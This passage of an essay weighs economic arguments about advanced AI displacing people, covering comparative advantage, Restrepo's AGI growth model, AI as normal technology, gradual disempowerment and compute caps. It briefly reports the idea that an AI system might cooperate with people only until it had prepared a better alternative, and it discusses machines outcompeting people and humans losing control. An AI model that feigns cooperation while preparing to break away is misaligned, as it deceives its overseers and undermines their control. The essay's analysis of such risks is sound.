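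Sotala calls the outcome a collective takeoff. The machines would trade with people to begin with, then increasingly with each other, until they had little use for people. He illustrates the change with a digital mind that thinks 1,000 times as fast as a human being and needs an hour's work done. If it hires a person, it has to wait an hour, which for the fast mind lasts

$$\frac{1{,}000 \text{ hours}}{24} \approx 42 \text{ days},$$

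or six weeks. Another digital mind of the same speed would finish in 3.6 seconds, which feels like an hour to both of them.

The delay isn't decisive by itself, because a fast mind could do other work while it waited, unless its next step depended on the result. Importers routinely do this during the six weeks they wait for a container ship. Sotala also limits the example to purely mental work, because a machine that needs something manufactured might as well order it from people. A commenter on his post thought slow manufacturing and transport would rule out a takeoff in minutes or days, and might stretch it over several decades.

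That would delay the machines' independence but not prevent it. *Human-AGI Integration and Trade* argues that machines would acquire the knowledge and resources to make one product after another, and would stop buying each from people once they could make it better themselves. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman expects companies run entirely by AI systems to be much faster and cheaper than the rest. Another reader of Sotala's post, Vadim Kosoy, added that an AI system might cooperate only until it had prepared a better alternative.

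### What comparative advantage guarantees

Economists have an old answer to the fear that machines will stop trading with people. David Ricardo showed in the early nineteenth century that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. What matters is how much of one good each gives up to make another. Take a person and a machine that can both repair equipment and design it:

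| | Person | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs in an hour | 2 | 10 |
| Designs in an hour | 1 | 1,000 |
| Designs given up for each repair | 0.5 | 100 |

The machine is better at both designing and repairing, but each repair takes time in which it could have produced 100 designs. The person gives up only half a design per repair. Suppose they trade 20 designs for each repair. In an hour, the person does two repairs and receives 40 designs, instead of the one she could have made herself. The machine gives up 40 designs for the two repairs, instead of the 200 it would forgo by doing them itself. Any rate between 0.5 and 100 designs per repair leaves both better off.

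The same table shows the limit on her wage. The machine could do the two repairs she does in an hour in 12 minutes, so nobody will pay her more per hour than 12 minutes of machine time costs. If the machine rents for $50 an hour, she can earn at most $10 an hour. If the rent falls to $5, she can earn at most $1, although her comparative advantage has not changed.

Cheaper machines would make many goods cheaper, so a worker's dollar might buy more. But food might not get cheaper, because growing it takes land and energy that the owners of machines also want. By Ricardo's argument, the worker gains something by trading, but the gain may not cover her food and rent. Horses presumably kept a comparative advantage at some kind of haulage after tractors arrived, but for most of them that work was worth less than their feed. The argument also holds only if both sides respect property, and a much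 stronger party might prefer to take what it wants.

### Work that nobody would miss

Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, mention the familiar comparison that people are to advanced AI as ants are to people. Some economists reply that even a superintelligence would trade with people, because its time has value. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out a version of this reply for a whole economy. He assumes that somebody develops artificial general intelligence (AGI), the knowledge of how to do every kind of valuable work with computers, and that computing power keeps growing.

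Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work must expand for the economy to keep growing. His examples include food and energy production, science, logistics and national defence. Supplementary work can stay the same size without limiting growth. He suggests crafts, hospitality, literature, judging court cases and perhaps academic economics as examples. In his model, computers eventually do all the bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, while some supplementary work may still be done entirely by people.

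If machines specialised and left some of the essential work to people, as Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage might suggest, the machines' part would keep expanding while the people's part stayed the same size. The economy would then stop growing until machines took over that part too. Restrepo adds that Ricardo's theory never required both sides to specialise completely. When a very large country trades with a small one, the large one may make both goods and set their prices.

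In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, the economy's output becomes

$$Y = A\,(Q + H).$$

Here $Q$ is the economy's computing power, $H$ is the computing power needed to replace all human workers, and $A$ is the output that each unit of computing power adds. Each worker earns $A$ times the computing power needed to replace her, just as the repairer earns at most 12 minutes of machine time. Supplementary work that people still do pays less than this, since otherwise it would be worth automating.

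Labour's share of income is $H/(Q+H)$, which falls towards zero as $Q$ grows. Restrepo cites estimates of $10^{16}$ to $10^{18}$ operations per second for a human brain and $10^{21}$ for all the world's computers. On those figures, computing power would have to grow by a factor of between 80,000 and 8 million to match eight billion brains and earn as much as people do. At the pace he gives for 1980 to 2007, a thousandfold in 27 years, that would take roughly 45 to 60 years, though companies are probably adding computing power faster now. He also cites an estimate that computing power could eventually reach $10^{54}$ operations per second, at which point the human share would be far too small to measure.

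Even so, Restrepo finds that total wages end up no lower than before AGI. If they fell below that level, a group of workers could move to a zone without AGI, produce as they used to, and earn their old wages. Competitive markets would not leave such an improvement unused, so wages can't fall that far. This argument works only if labour and computing power are the only scarce inputs. Restrepo acknowledges that if production also needs something like land, the zone has to compete for it with the AGI economy. Landowners would then do well, while people with only their labour to sell might not.

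Replying to Restrepo in *Discussion*, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) consider the benefit to workers much less certain. Rare minerals could be as scarce as land. The people who own the AI systems might also gain enough political power to change the rules, and workers might then no longer be paid what their work is worth. Thompson and colleagues still expect some jobs to last a long time because automating them costs too much. They cite a study of tasks that computer vision can already do, which found that human workers would remain cheaper at many of them for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

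Fortune (2026) slightly overstated the optimistic part of Restrepo's argument. It reported him as arguing that most human work won't be automated, but he only raises the possibility that much of today's work may never be. He also concludes that AGI wouldn't by itself lead to a singularity. If computers do the science as well, the economy in his model grows faster than computing power, but at a steady rate. This result depends on his assumption that computing power grows at a fixed rate whatever the AI systems do. If they also learned to make chips faster, the feedback loops in the model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues could still produce explosive growth.

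Restrepo's title refers to people no longer being needed, a loss they would suffer even if they kept their jobs and their pay. If half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in his AGI economy output would barely fall. A potter there might have plenty of customers and a comfortable income, but other people would prosper without her work.

### AI as normal technology

People could keep a role because their work is still needed or because they decide what machines do. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep the second role. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed nearly everything without becoming anyone's rival, and they object to treating AI as a separate species. They present their thesis as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation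 for how to treat AI.

The prediction begins with how quickly AI changes work. Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, describes four stages in which people invent a method, build products that use it, adopt those products, and slowly change their work to benefit from them. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors because their owners had to rearrange the buildings. A model's test results are therefore a poor guide to how soon it will change a hospital or a tax office.

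Narayanan and Kapoor then predict that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI, much as factory workers went from lifting things to minding machines. People would specify what they want, audit the results, limit what a system has permission to do and install automatic cut-offs, without having to approve every step. This is close to Brin's division of labour, but with organisations instead of implants. Narayanan and Kapoor expect businesses to want such control because a badly controlled system makes too many costly mistakes. They also think existing institutions can largely maintain it. According to a course page from Aalborg University, Denmark could adapt its present regulations if AI is a normal technology, but might need entirely new institutions if it isn't.

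The business argument for keeping people involved is strong while AI systems make many mistakes that people can catch. It weakens as the systems improve, and Gwern's point about the drawbacks of waiting for approval becomes stronger. The argument may hold longest for rare and expensive disasters, which a company can't afford to learn about by trial and error.

Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. AI has since outdone elite debaters and professional fundraisers in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. These results don't refute the prediction, because giving a few pence to charity is a mild sacrifice, but they come closer than Narayanan and Kapoor probably expected.

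*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 response on LessWrong, suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may explain why people read the essay, but not whether it is right. Narayanan and Kapoor have complained about their supporters too. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they note that interest in the essay surged after OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, apparently because the model had disappointed people. They consider it strange to change one's view of AI's whole future over a single product, and presumably they would think so even if the product were impressive.

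Narayanan and Kapoor gave their most useful clarification in November 2025, in a joint statement with Daniel Kokotajlo and others who had written *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. Both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until somebody built strong AGI, and that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived in the near future. Much of their disagreement is therefore about whether and when strong AGI will be built. Because Narayanan and Kapoor accept this exception, their position supports the people-plus-tools view less than the word "normal" suggests.

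### Losing influence by degrees

People could also lose control without any machine seizing it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) observe that economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well at present. They say this is partly because people deliberately steer these systems, for instance by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. It is also because the systems can't function without human work, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. This second influence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen what happens without it.

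Their argument then goes roughly like this:

1. Companies and governments replace people with AI systems wherever these are cheaper or better, and those that refuse fall behind.
2. The economy and the state then depend less on people, so they have less reason to serve them.
3. People also find it harder to push back. A strike achieves little when machines can do the work, and consumers have less to spend if wages make up a smaller share of income.
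4. The losses reinforce one another. Companies that have grown rich through AI can pay for influence over politics and culture, which helps them to replace more people.
5. Eventually people can't regain their influence, even though no AI system ever rebelled.

A state that lives on income tax, for example, needs its citizens to earn money, while one that lives on taxes from AI companies could neglect them and remain rich. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even the cruellest governments of the past relied on their people, and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet people's basic needs. A government with machines for soldiers and officials wouldn't depend on people in this way.

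They distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable but decide less and less. Suppose wages make up 60 per cent of an economy, as in the United States, and double while the economy grows a thousandfold. Workers are then twice as rich, but their share has fallen to 0.12 per cent, and nearly everything the economy produces is for somebody or something else. This is compatible with Restrepo's claim that wages hold up. In absolute disempowerment, machines outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people can no longer afford necessities. The repairer who earns a dollar an hour would be in this position if the price of food rose.

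The second step in the argument is the most debatable. Modern societies spend a great deal on pensioners and on people too ill to work, whose labour they don't need. Norway has lived partly on oil money for half a century and still represents its citizens well. But pensioners have votes and working relatives, and Norway was a democracy before it found oil. Both cases suggest that good institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them, at least for some decades, but they don't show that such institutions would survive if nearly everyone became unnecessary at once.

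*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) examines gradual scenarios of this kind and finds a common assumption that technology keeps progressing without interruption while people lose power. It is reasonable to question this assumption, because AI systems depend on chip factories, power stations and political stability, and a society in which most people had lost their income might not maintain all of these. Progress could stall before people were completely disempowered, though a long period of disorder would be a bad way for them to keep their role.

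Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a plausible concrete plan to stop the process. Making each AI system obey its owner isn't enough, because the owners face competitive pressure too. A manager who would rather keep her human staff may have to choose between replacing them and losing the company.

### Keeping AI a tool on purpose

If competition pushes people out, they could agree to limit it. The essay *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023; revised March 2025) proposes this. Anthony Aguirre is a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI. He thinks the danger comes from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. A system with one or two of these can be extremely useful and remain under control. For example, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins excels at one task and has no goals of its own.

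Aguirre would therefore let companies build powerful tools but stop them from building systems that combine all three. His main method is a legal cap on computing power of around $10^{27}$ operations to train a model and $10^{20}$ operations a second to run it. He would also impose strict liability on companies that build the riskiest combinations. Computing power is easier to police than ideas because very few companies can make the most advanced chips.

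The cap for running a model, $10^{20}$ operations a second, is quite high. By the estimates Restrepo cites, it equals the computing power of 100 to 10,000 human brains. A fixed cap would also become less strict over time. If algorithms keep getting three times as efficient every year, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, after five years a company could do 243 times as much with the same computing power. To keep the cap equally strict, governments would have to keep lowering it, against the wishes of everyone who had built a business just below it.

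Aguirre doesn't expect people to stay central without intervention. In a chapter on the website Keep The Future Human, he warns of companies run by AI systems and of financial markets too fast and complex for anyone to understand or control. He wants legal restrictions on machines because he agrees with the autonomous account that they could become capable of filling people's roles. In his view, people would have to choose to stay central, and keep choosing it as the alternative became cheaper. A later chapter, *Engineering the future*, adds "at least for a while!" when it considers what to do if we decide not to let machines supplant humanity.
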